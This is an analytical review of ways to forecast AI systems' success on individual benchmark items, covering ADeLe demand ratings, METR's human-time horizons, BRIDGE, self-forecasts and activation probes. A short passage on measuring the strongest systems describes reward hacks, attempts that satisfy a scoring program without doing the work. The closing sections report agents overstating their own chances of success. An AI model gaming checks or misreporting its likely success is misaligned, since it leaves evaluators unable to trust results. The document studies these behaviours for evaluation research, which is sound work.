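Five people rated a sample of items on each scale, then reached a consensus through the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgments after seeing those of others. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the r_WG index, which is 1 if raters agree exactly and 0 if their ratings vary as much as random ones would. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83 before they reached a consensus, and agreement between GPT-4o and the consensus averaged 0.86.

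These figures still allow sizeable differences between raters. Under the standard formula for r_WG, two raters who are one level apart on a six-level scale score 0.83, so an average of 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 of a level. The index can also be high when most items have the same level. For spatio-physical reasoning, GPT-4o and the human consensus both gave level 0 to 29 of the 50 sampled items, so a rater who gave 0 to every item would have matched the consensus on all 29.

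Among 900 ratings, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was never two or more levels below the human consensus, though it was sometimes that far above it. For example, it rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied sciences, while the human raters gave it 0, perhaps because they counted biology as a natural science.

The ratings are fairly stable. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, the new ratings agreed with the old ones at 0.92. DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, agreed with the human consensus at 0.83, almost as well as GPT-4o did, and its ratings gave similar forecasts. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models even when another model did the rating, so its predictability did not depend on its being the rater.

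### Forecasts for new items, tasks and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues compared the ratings with two assessors that read the question's text. One is a random forest using GloVe embeddings, and the other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model they fine-tuned to predict success. In the supplement, they also tested smaller sets of ratings and GPT-4o's single rating of the question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 15 models, with more weight for models that solved more items.

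| Basis of the forecast | New items | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings, by GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All ratings, by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Six of GPT-4o's ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
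| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The *Nature* supplement gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the first row, within 0.001 of the preprint. (Its captions for the last row seem to swap withheld tasks and withheld benchmarks, which hardly matters because both figures round to 0.70.)

On withheld benchmarks, the ratings outperformed both text-based assessors. They were also much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the embeddings and 0.12 for the fine-tuned model. This is good evidence that general ratings carry over to new material better than the features these two assessors learned.

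The comparison with embeddings overstates the advantage of ratings because it uses GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The assessor averages these lists over the question, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same embedding. On withheld benchmarks, the assessor's AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.40, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing. It had probably learned which words were associated with hard benchmarks, and the pattern reversed on new ones. In Ge and colleagues' test on withheld coding benchmarks, embeddings trailed ratings by only 0.02 to 0.03, although those benchmarks were also more alike.

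The fine-tuned Llama is a stronger baseline, but it is compared with ratings from GPT-4o, a much more capable model. The second row of the table is a fairer comparison because a Llama of the same size produced the ratings. Using those ratings worked worse than fine-tuning on new items and withheld tasks, and better by only 0.02 on withheld benchmarks. Some of ADeLe's advantage therefore comes from having a capable model read each question, not from the rubrics.

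Of the alternatives, the single difficulty rating most weakens the case for the other ratings. It scored 0.70 on withheld benchmarks, and the other ratings added only about 0.05. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because a five-point rating sorts items into at most five groups and each tie within a group counts as half. A difficulty rating from 0 to 100 might do better.

The loss on withheld benchmarks also varied by model. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell from 0.88 on new items to 0.83 on withheld benchmarks. For o1, which reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Since the strongest current systems also reason this way, 0.71 is probably a better guide than the average of 0.75 to how well ADeLe would predict their performance.

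Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to gaps in the data. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and some benchmarks, such as a set of chemistry tasks, have profiles that hardly overlap with the rest. The researchers expect that a battery with better coverage would make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for new items. They also argue that errors in grading and rating lower all the figures. Both arguments are reasonable, but confirming the first would require a larger battery.

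### How much of this is skill within a task

Zhou and colleagues pool all 63 tasks, so their AUROCs partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. The task sizes are public, so we can work out how much this matters.

GPT-4o solved 71.3% of the 16,108 items, which gives about 53 million pairs of one solved and one failed item. In at most 2.6% of these pairs, both items come from the same task. A task with n items has at most n²/4 such pairs, which happens when the system solves exactly half the items, and these maximums add up to about 1.4 million over the 63 tasks.

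The forest's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on new items therefore almost entirely reflects how well it compares items from different tasks. If its AUROC within tasks rose from 0.5 to 1, the overall figure would rise by only about 0.013.

The forest may still predict well within tasks. Ratings vary within many of them, and models probably do fail level-5 physics questions more often than level-3 ones. But the published figures can't confirm this, and the results for atypicality, volume and unguessability give some reason for doubt. Predictions from those three ratings alone reached an AUROC of 0.74 on new items, yet unguessability largely depends on whether a benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, which is usually the same for every item in a task. Researchers could check how well the forest predicts within tasks by calculating the AUROC for each task from the same data.

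### Whether the profile explains the forecast

Zhou and colleagues present ADeLe as a way to explain results as well as predict them. In their four-ability example, the system fails because its second ability is too low for the item. But the random forest is trained directly on ratings and results, without the ability profile, so the shortfall in the profile did not produce the forecast.

The supplement does test forecasts that come from the profile alone. For each scale, the researchers take the system's ability a minus the item's demand d and turn it into a probability, σ(a − d). They then combine the 18 probabilities with the chance of a lucky guess, g:

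S = [ (Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + g^r) / 19 ]^(1/r).

With r = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of r give more weight to the scales where the system falls short. Of the three values tested, r = 0.25 was the best, with an average AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11. The forest's figures on new items were 0.84 and 0.01.

The formula also conflicts with the explanation, which implies that a system will fail an item if any one ability is too low, whatever its other strengths. Suppose a system exceeds the demand by two levels on 17 scales and falls two levels short on one. The probabilities are 88% on each of the 17 and 12% on the other. Ignoring guesses, the formula with r = 0.25 forecasts success at 81%, compared with 88% if there were no shortfall. The clear gap in one ability lowers the forecast only slightly because the other 17 scales outweigh it.

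A random forest can learn that one high demand is enough to cause failure. But the thresholds in its trees, which explain its predictions, are harder to read than a comparison of an item's demand profile with the system's ability profile. Users of ADeLe therefore get an accurate forecast from the forest and a simple explanation from the profile comparison, with no guarantee that the two match.

### How far to trust an ability of 4.3

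The rule for choosing items can make a system look weak at something it does perfectly. The natural-science curve uses items whose other levels are no higher than their natural-science level, so the other demands can rise with it. Suppose a system knows all the natural science it needs but fails every item that demands level 3 or more of logical reasoning, and that logic levels are spread evenly from 0 to the permitted maximum. The system would then fail a growing share of items as the natural-science level rises above 2, even though it never lacks the science.

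| Natural-science level | Permitted logic levels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 0 to 5 | 50% |

The curve crosses 50% at level 5, so the system's natural-science ability is estimated at about 5, although none of the failures were caused by natural-science demands.

Zhou and colleagues chose this rule because items that demand only one ability are very rare. They acknowledge that it makes the curves depend on how demands correlate in their battery. In that battery, learning and abstraction correlates strongly with logical reasoning and with the scales for metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), in two cases above 0.8. They argue that the scales are still distinct, because even a correlation of 0.8 leaves some items with a high level on one scale and a low level on the other. This is right about the scales, but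 the curves can separate the abilities only if the battery has enough of those items.

A second problem affects strong systems. To make every curve eventually fall, the fitting procedure adds an artificial data point, a success rate of zero at level 20, and gives it half of the total weight. This point makes little difference for a system whose success already drops steeply between levels 2 and 5, but it can determine the result for a system that rarely fails.

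If a system solves 90%, 88%, 87% and 85% of items at levels 2 to 5, a least-squares curve fitted to those four points crosses 50% at about level 17. Adding the imaginary point at level 20 moves the crossing to about level 9, and putting it at level 10 instead moves the crossing to about level 6. We can't learn much about the system from any of these numbers, because it was never tested on items hard enough to make it fail half the time.

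The researchers consider zero success at level 20 plausible, given what the levels mean. That is certainly plausible for people, since level 10 already corresponds to a group of ten billion. That is more people than are alive, so nobody could check a higher level by testing people. A machine may not follow the same pattern. Pocket calculators, for example, don't follow it in arithmetic.

This matters more as systems improve. The *Nature* version uses the same 15 models as the preprint. The strongest, o1, came out in 2024 and already solved 84% of the battery. Zhou and colleagues say the battery has very few good items at level 5 and above. They propose keeping the current levels and rating those items on a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+. Old and new scores would then stay comparable, and curves for stronger systems could be fitted to real failures.

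The existing profiles are more informative about how the 15 models differ. Larger models had more knowledge. Reasoning models scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also on identifying relevant information and on mind modelling. The mind modelling result depends on only about 300 items. Within the Llama family, going from 90 to 405 billion parameters brought only small gains on nearly every scale.

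### What benchmarks demand

Researchers can also use ratings to check a benchmark before testing any system on it. A good test of logical reasoning should contain items at many levels of the logical reasoning scale and demand little of any other ability. Many of the 20 benchmarks in ADeLe fail one of these conditions. The Civil Service Examination, which is meant to measure logical reasoning, also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover too narrow a range of levels to separate systems well.

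In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to examine why some papers conclude that language models can reason and others that they cannot. They rate additional benchmarks that people cite as evidence for either side.

| Benchmark | Typical levels for reasoning | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | Low | Very little |
| MATH500, competition problems | 2 to 3 | Knowledge of formal sciences |
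| GPQA, graduate science | About 3 | Expert knowledge |
| OlymMATH, easy half | About 3, some 4 | Formal knowledge, atypicality, volume |
| OlymMATH, hard half | Mostly 4 | The same, slightly higher |
| USAMO 2025, written proofs | 4 to 5 | Formal knowledge, atypicality, volume |

A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scores close to 100% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. According to the researchers, the model has an intermediate level of reasoning, and the two halves of OlymMATH lie on either side of the difficulty at which its success rate falls fastest. Asking what level of reasoning a model has is better than asking whether it "can reason", because a single level can account for both the first score and the last, which someone could otherwise cite as evidence for opposite answers.

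The ratings suggest a similar explanation for the collapse in accuracy in *The Illusion of Thinking*. As the puzzles grow, volume rises much more than reasoning demands do, so length alone could cause the collapse. But length does not explain why most models failed a River Crossing puzzle with only 11 moves. They may have failed because River Crossing, unlike the other three puzzles, is also rated as demanding mind modelling, to keep track of which characters can be left together.

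However, a demand profile does not show which ability accounts for the differences between systems' scores. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their ratings that high scores on GPQA mainly reflect expert knowledge. Jiang and colleagues found correlations suggesting that differences between systems on a graduate-level science benchmark reflect multi-step quantitative reasoning more than recall. Both findings can be true, because if all recent systems have the knowledge that a benchmark demands, the differences in their scores will come from something else.

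### Categories from human psychology

The cognitive scales come from research on human intelligence and animal cognition, with some additions from AI. A critic can object that these categories may not fit machines. People who are good at one kind of verbal problem tend to be good at others because human minds develop in similar ways. But a language model might have no single ability that corresponds to "critical thinking", and its failures might depend on something no psychologist has named, such as how the tokenizer splits a word. Zhou and colleagues accept part of this objection, and left out working memory and processing speed because these concepts are not very informative about AI.

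Their main reply is that a scale is justified if it predicts results. They compared ADeLe with Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals from remembering facts to evaluating arguments, and with Miller and Tang's six types of practical work, such as summarising and reviewing. On withheld benchmarks, Bloom's taxonomy had an average AUROC of 0.58 and Miller and Tang's categories had 0.56, compared with 0.75 for ADeLe. Having more scales doesn't explain the gap, since six of ADeLe's ratings alone reached 0.74. The researchers picked those six for their importance across the whole battery, though, which gives them a small advantage.

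The scales' success as a group does not show that each one measures the ability it is named after, because the forest will use any rating that helps separate passes from failures. The most useful rating was for calibrating knowns and unknowns, which is supposed to measure how far an item requires the system to recognise the limits of its knowledge. GPT-4o may simply have given high levels on this scale to questions that seemed hard. If so, the forecasts would be just as good, but it would be wrong to explain a failure by saying that the system misjudged its own knowledge.

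There is also little evidence that some of the scales predict failure on their own. The researchers tested each scale on items where no other demand was higher. Higher levels went with more failures on every scale except spatio-physical reasoning, 17 of the 18, but the correlations were weak for mind modelling, everyday knowledge and social-science knowledge. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of suitable items and keep the scales. That makes sense for a battery that will grow, but for now ability scores on these scales deserve less trust.

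Some ratings are also more useful for forecasting one family of models than another. Logical reasoning was the second most important rating for the Llama models but was not in the top ten for the DeepSeek models. This human category may describe the failures of some systems better than those of others, or the DeepSeek models may have been good enough at logic that their results depended mainly on other demands.

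To find out whether the categories describe real causes, researchers would have to change one demand at a time, because better forecasts can't settle the question. They could take items that a system fails, supposedly for lack of natural-science knowledge, and add the missing facts to the question. If the system then passes more often than it does when they add irrelevant facts of the same length, the result supports the explanation.

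In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's secondary authors, who says his opinion is likely biased, looks forward to similar scales for propensities, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Human categories may be harder to transfer to propensities. More knowledge never hurts, but Zhou and colleagues note that both extremes of a personality trait are usually bad, so a curve that only falls would not work.

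### Finer tags within one subject

*Beyond Scores* (2026) takes a narrower approach, tagging items with fine-grained abilities instead of rating them on general scales. It reports AUCs of about 0.77 to 0.86 for forecasts from one mathematics benchmark to another. These are higher than ADeLe's 0.75 on withheld benchmarks, but the two tests are not equally hard. Mathematics benchmarks contain similar kinds of problems, while some of ADeLe's withheld benchmarks, such as the set of chemistry tasks, demand combinations of abilities that hardly occur in the rest of the battery.

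Fine-grained tags can give a more useful reason for a failure, since a teacher or developer can do more with "weak at modular arithmetic" than with "quantitative reasoning 3.8". But a tag for modular arithmetic doesn't apply to items about contracts or diagnoses, and covering every subject in the same detail would take so many tags that there would be few items to learn from for most of them. General scales avoid this by describing every item with the same 19 numbers, but they treat very different items as alike.

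## Human completion time as a scale of difficulty

ADeLe bases only one of its ratings, volume, on the time a person would need to complete an item. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses that time as its only measure of difficulty. This method needs no rubric and no record of other systems' answers, but someone has to time people on each item or estimate how long they would take.

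Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 items, which METR calls tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the easiest, choosing which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest takes eight hours, and the goal is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the items, and an item's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (For times of 30 minutes and two hours, that is one hour.)

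### From length to a forecast

The chance that a system succeeds on an item of length t is

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

METR fits h and β to each system's results. When the task length t equals h, the system's chance of success p is 50%, so h is its *50% time horizon*. Each time t doubles, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by the slope β.

This is an IRT formula in which log₂ t, measured by timing people, replaces the difficulty b estimated from systems' answers. A system's horizon therefore doesn't change when researchers add systems to the matrix, and they can use the formula to forecast performance on an item that no AI system has attempted.

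On this original suite, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The log-odds are 0 at a 50% chance and ln 4 = 1.39 at an 80% chance, and the two lengths are log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings apart, so

β = 1.39 / 3.42 = 0.41.

A one-hour item is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which gives a forecast of σ(0.41 × 2.27) = 72%.

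| Item length | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

These forecasts are less precise than they look because METR's 95% confidence interval for the horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the slope stays at 0.41, the forecast for a one-hour item ranges from 59% to 86% across that interval.

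The slope is uncertain too. In a later note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) left out one family of similar items at a time and predicted results on the omitted family. Forecasts were most accurate when all systems shared one slope, which suggests that separate slopes add more noise than information. The average slope on the original suite was about 0.6. With that slope and the same horizon, Claude Opus 4.5's chance of succeeding on a one-hour item would be 80%.

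Failures on very easy items cause part of the problem. The logistic curve can fit them only by becoming flatter, which raises a strong system's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. When METR counted every Claude Opus 4.6 result on items under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

### What the forecast assumes about the item

The formula uses only the item's length, so every one-hour item gets the same forecast. That is reasonable only if the new item resembles METR's items, which are self-contained, well specified, and scorable by a program.

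The prediction also depends on whose completion time is used. METR's professionals are skilled but don't know the project they are working on. Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own programs. One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81 minutes. The formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 92% chance of success based on the maintainer's time and 68% based on the contractor's. The older models in that experiment did about as well as the contractors' times implied and worse than the maintainers' times implied, though there were only five faults.

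Completion times are noisy even when the right kind of person is timed. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of an item's true length. When nobody has completed an item under timed conditions, METR relies on an expert's estimate, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. For an estimate of one hour, that range runs from 15 minutes, where Claude Opus 4.5 has an 85% chance of success, to four hours, where its chance is 53%.

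The forecast also applies only to the way the researchers ran the system. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning, and found a 50% horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

### How much of the difficulty length explains

Kwa and colleagues averaged each item's success rate over all the models and found that the logarithm of human completion time explained about 80% of the variation. This is a strong relationship, but it was measured on items ranging from one second to 30 hours, or almost 17 doublings, and most users care about a much narrower range.

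Suppose items of the same length always vary equally in difficulty. If the spread of lengths (in doublings) is half as wide, the share of variation in difficulty that length explains falls from 80% to 50%, and if it is a quarter as wide, to 20%. Jobs that take between 15 minutes and four hours span four doublings, about a quarter of METR's range.

In the measurements METR publishes on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the items that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives all of these items a chance of success between 44% and 59%. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed items, an assessor given each item's true success rate would have an AUROC of 0.94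 within this band. Most of these failures could therefore be predicted in principle, but not from the length of the items.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's newer suite, with 228 items and 26 AI systems. If length determined the chance of success and each attempt were independent, a system's attempts at the same item would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The observed rate was 83%.

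Nguyen and Fithian also replaced the straight line between log length and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so items in that range are about equally hard for AI on average. The straight line, by contrast, gives a system with an 8-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 a 77% chance of success on a 2-minute item and 24% on a 30-minute one.

One possible reason for the flat stretch is that short items include fixed overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on items of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time lengthens an item without necessarily making it harder for an AI system.

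The flexible curve forecast results on withheld families of items more accurately than the straight line did, by all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the gain was for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curve and the line nearly coincide.

### Untidy items

To test whether messiness explains some of the remaining variation, Kwa and colleagues rated the items from two of their three sources, the two with longer items, on 16 factors. These include whether the situation is novel, whether a resource is limited, and whether the environment changes while the system works. Each factor that applies adds one point.

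Systems did worse on messier items than length alone would predict. Each extra messiness point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness explained a quarter of the variation that length did not. For two items of the same length, a four-point difference in messiness corresponds to a difference in success rate of about 32 percentage points. That is almost as large as the gap between the forecasts for a 15-minute item and a 4-hour-49-minute item in the table above.

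The effect may be smaller for newer systems, because the researchers chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time. But METR's items are tidy compared with ordinary work. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A forecast of performance on such work based on length alone is probably too high, and extending the 8-point rule to it would be guesswork.

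Success rates on messier and tidier items rose at similar speeds between 2023 and 2025. This supports using horizons to track progress over time, even if they overestimate how well a system does on messy work.

### Different horizons for different work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. For the best models of early 2025, the horizons on software, mathematics and science questions were about 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter. With a slope of 0.6, a system's chance of succeeding on a one-hour item is 61% if its horizon is 100 minutes, but only 5% if its horizon is 2 minutes. A forecast of on-screen office work based on a software horizon can therefore be badly wrong.

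The computer-use horizons are rough estimates. For many of the benchmarks, only overall scores were published, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 instead of measuring it.

In some domains, a time horizon means little because longer items are only slightly harder. METR excluded benchmarks where, for most models, the odds of failure rose by less than a factor of 1.28 with each doubling of task length. In one test of video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. But the video result is weak evidence against human time as a measure of difficulty, because a person can skip through a long video to find the answer.

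*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use jobs, is a better test because annotators estimated how long a skilled user would need.

| Time for a skilled user | Share of items that are hard for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Task length also helps predict difficulty here, but almost half of the tasks that people finish quickly are still hard for AI. The paper attributes this to the demands of seeing and using the screen, which barely slow a person down. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, in which human completion time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant work.

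### Measuring the strongest systems

METR's suite has too few long items to measure the strongest current systems. No item takes longer than 30 hours, and METR warned in May 2026, when it added its result for Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian treat that result as the end of the series. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software market, therefore leaves out models measured above 16 hours when it extends the trend.

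With so few long items, a handful of results can determine a horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR used only items it had not published. Most of the difference came from a few long machine-learning items. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public items, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of work.

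Cheating also complicates estimates of a system's horizon. METR checks for "reward hacks", attempts that satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, and reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose a system passes 60% of its attempts at 16-hour items, but half of those passes are reward hacks. If the slope is 0.6 and we use only these items, the horizon is about 26 hours when the hacks count as successes and about 6 hours when they count as failures. METR has said its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how it scores cheating.

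More items would reduce most of these uncertainties, but long ones are expensive to write and to time. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors says the team chose the horizon because people can interpret it, although it is "not very data-efficient".

High reliability is even harder to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied items in each band of lengths. Almost all of the items would have to be free of faults, because if 2% were impossible to pass, no system could reach 99% at any length.

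### From AI answers back to human time

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reverses METR's method by using AI systems' answers to estimate how long an item would take a person. This could place a new benchmark on the time scale without paying people to attempt it.

They combined results from METR's 170 items with results from four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (security puzzles). About half of the cells in the response matrix had results. They fitted the two-parameter IRT model to these results to estimate each item's difficulty b, then used METR's human times to fit a line,

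log(human time) = slope × b + intercept.

The line explained 81% of the variation on METR's items. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26, so if an item with b = 0 took 30 minutes, an item with b = 2 would take 30 × 2.26² ≈ 153 minutes.

On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded time of the first human solution. However, the estimates explained only 45% of the variation in those times, so they indicate the rough scale better than they distinguish between items. Liu and colleagues left out every item that no model had solved, because IRT can't reliably estimate the difficulty of such items. The method therefore can't estimate human times for items that current systems can't solve, which are the ones METR most needs.

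On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's time estimates matched the annotators' time categories better than estimates that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made from the items' descriptions. But the categories assume an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code, whereas BRIDGE's times are for someone new to it. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four items from the "under 15 minutes" category.

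The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found also limits BRIDGE. If 2-minute and 30-minute items are equally hard for AI, we can't tell from AI answers whether a new item takes people 2 minutes or 30. BRIDGE would also greatly overestimate human times for items that are quick for people but hard for AI, such as many in OSWorld 2.0.

Liu and colleagues find that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues reported. They call this independent validation, but it is only partly independent because BRIDGE uses METR's items and human times to set its scale.

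Like other IRT methods, BRIDGE can't forecast results on items that no system has attempted, so its main use is to translate existing results into hours.

### One scale for many kinds of failure

Hours are much easier to understand than an ability score of 1.4. A manager can compare "half of the software jobs that take a contractor five hours" with the work in their own office. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" for very different kinds of work. It notes exceptions for some simple spatial problems and for jobs that AI can do quickly but that would take people an extremely long time.

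The time scale seems to add little to comparisons between systems. Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each system an ability score, and the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that a horizon may add little information beyond a system's accuracy on the benchmark. Its main benefit would then be that people can understand it.

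Human completion time is less useful for explaining why a system failed a particular item. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and found that in 16 of them it had given up or submitted an answer too early. Of 31 failures by an older GPT-4 model, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, which was the most common cause. A developer could work on either fault, but an item's completion time doesn't indicate which one to expect.

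The curve describes how success varies between whole items of different lengths. It does not establish that length causes failure or predict what happens when someone changes an item's length, so splitting a job into shorter ones need not help. The formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 43% chance on an eight-hour item and a 72% chance on a one-hour item. If someone replaced the eight-hour item with eight one-hour items that all had to succeed, and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success would be 0.72⁸, or about 7%.

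## Predicting failure from the model's own signals

The time a person needs for an item, the item's embedding and its demand levels are the same for every AI system, so they don't reflect what happens inside a particular model when it processes the item. One obscure fact may appear many times in a model's training data and another not at all, and the model's behaviour or internal state might reveal the difference.

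Researchers use three signals of this kind.

| Signal | What goes in | When it is available | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | The question, and the answer if there is one | Before or after answering | A short reply, plus the answer if the forecast comes after it |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several answers to the same question | After answering | Several complete answers |
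| Probe | The model's internal activations as it processes the question | Before answering | One pass over the question, once someone has trained the probe |

The simplest signal is a forecast the model states when asked how likely it is to succeed, from 0 to 100. This method needs no training data and works with models whose internals are secret.

To measure agreement, Lugoloobi and colleagues sample K answers and calculate

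agreement = 1 − H / ln K, where H = −Σ q ln q

and q is the share of the answers that give each result. If four of five answers are 12 and one is 15, H is 0.50 and the agreement is 0.69. It is 1 if all five match and 0 if all five differ. A model that makes the same mistake every time also scores 1, so agreement can't detect consistent errors. The answers must be comparable, too. Numbers are, but two correct essays rarely match word for word, and Kuhn and colleagues (2023) introduced semantic entropy to allow for different wordings of the same meaning.

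Measuring agreement among repeated answers is expensive. MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, has 5,000 test problems, and having five models answer each one five times cost about $78 at the prices Lugoloobi and colleagues used.

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use the activations at the question's last token. They average these separately over questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then score a new question by its position along the line between the two averages.

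Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 2) for correct answers and (1, −2) for incorrect ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new question with activations (3, 2) lies (0.5, 2) from the midpoint, so its score is (0.5 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 1.9. The positive score puts it on the side of the correct answers. The score can be used to rank questions, but it is not a probability.

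Training this probe on 10,000 questions takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, and as few as 160 questions gave robust results. Most of the computation goes into running the model to collect activations and answers. Outsiders can't train a probe on a model whose developer keeps the activations private.

### Overconfident forecasts

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two kinds of judgment that models make about their own answers. P(True) is the probability that an answer already given is correct, and P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question. They found that models could accurately estimate whether answers to multiple-choice questions were correct, and could predict which questions they would answer correctly.

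Later results on harder tasks are less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their success on each of 1,140 Python problems and separately had them attempt the problems. Every model forecast a higher success rate than it achieved, although most ranked the problems better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at forecasting. Only the Claude models seemed to improve, both ranking problems more accurately and becoming less overconfident. The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the problem before giving its forecast.

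Feedback only partly corrected the models' overconfidence. In another experiment, the models received nine problems in a row and learned the result of each one they attempted. The researchers chose problems so that each model had a 50% chance of success. On the ninth problem, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

The gap can be much larger for agents. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each problem, and a second agent running on the same model predicted whether the first would succeed. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the program's files but not run code, and after the attempt it could also read the proposed repair.

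| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The agents' forecasts before the attempt had Brier scores of 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. Someone who knew each model's actual success rate and forecast it for every problem would have been more accurate, scoring 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

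Faulty tests may account for part of the gap, since OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken. But even if the tests had rejected a correct repair on every broken item, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate would rise only to about 65%, still below its forecasts. The other two models would also remain below their forecasts.

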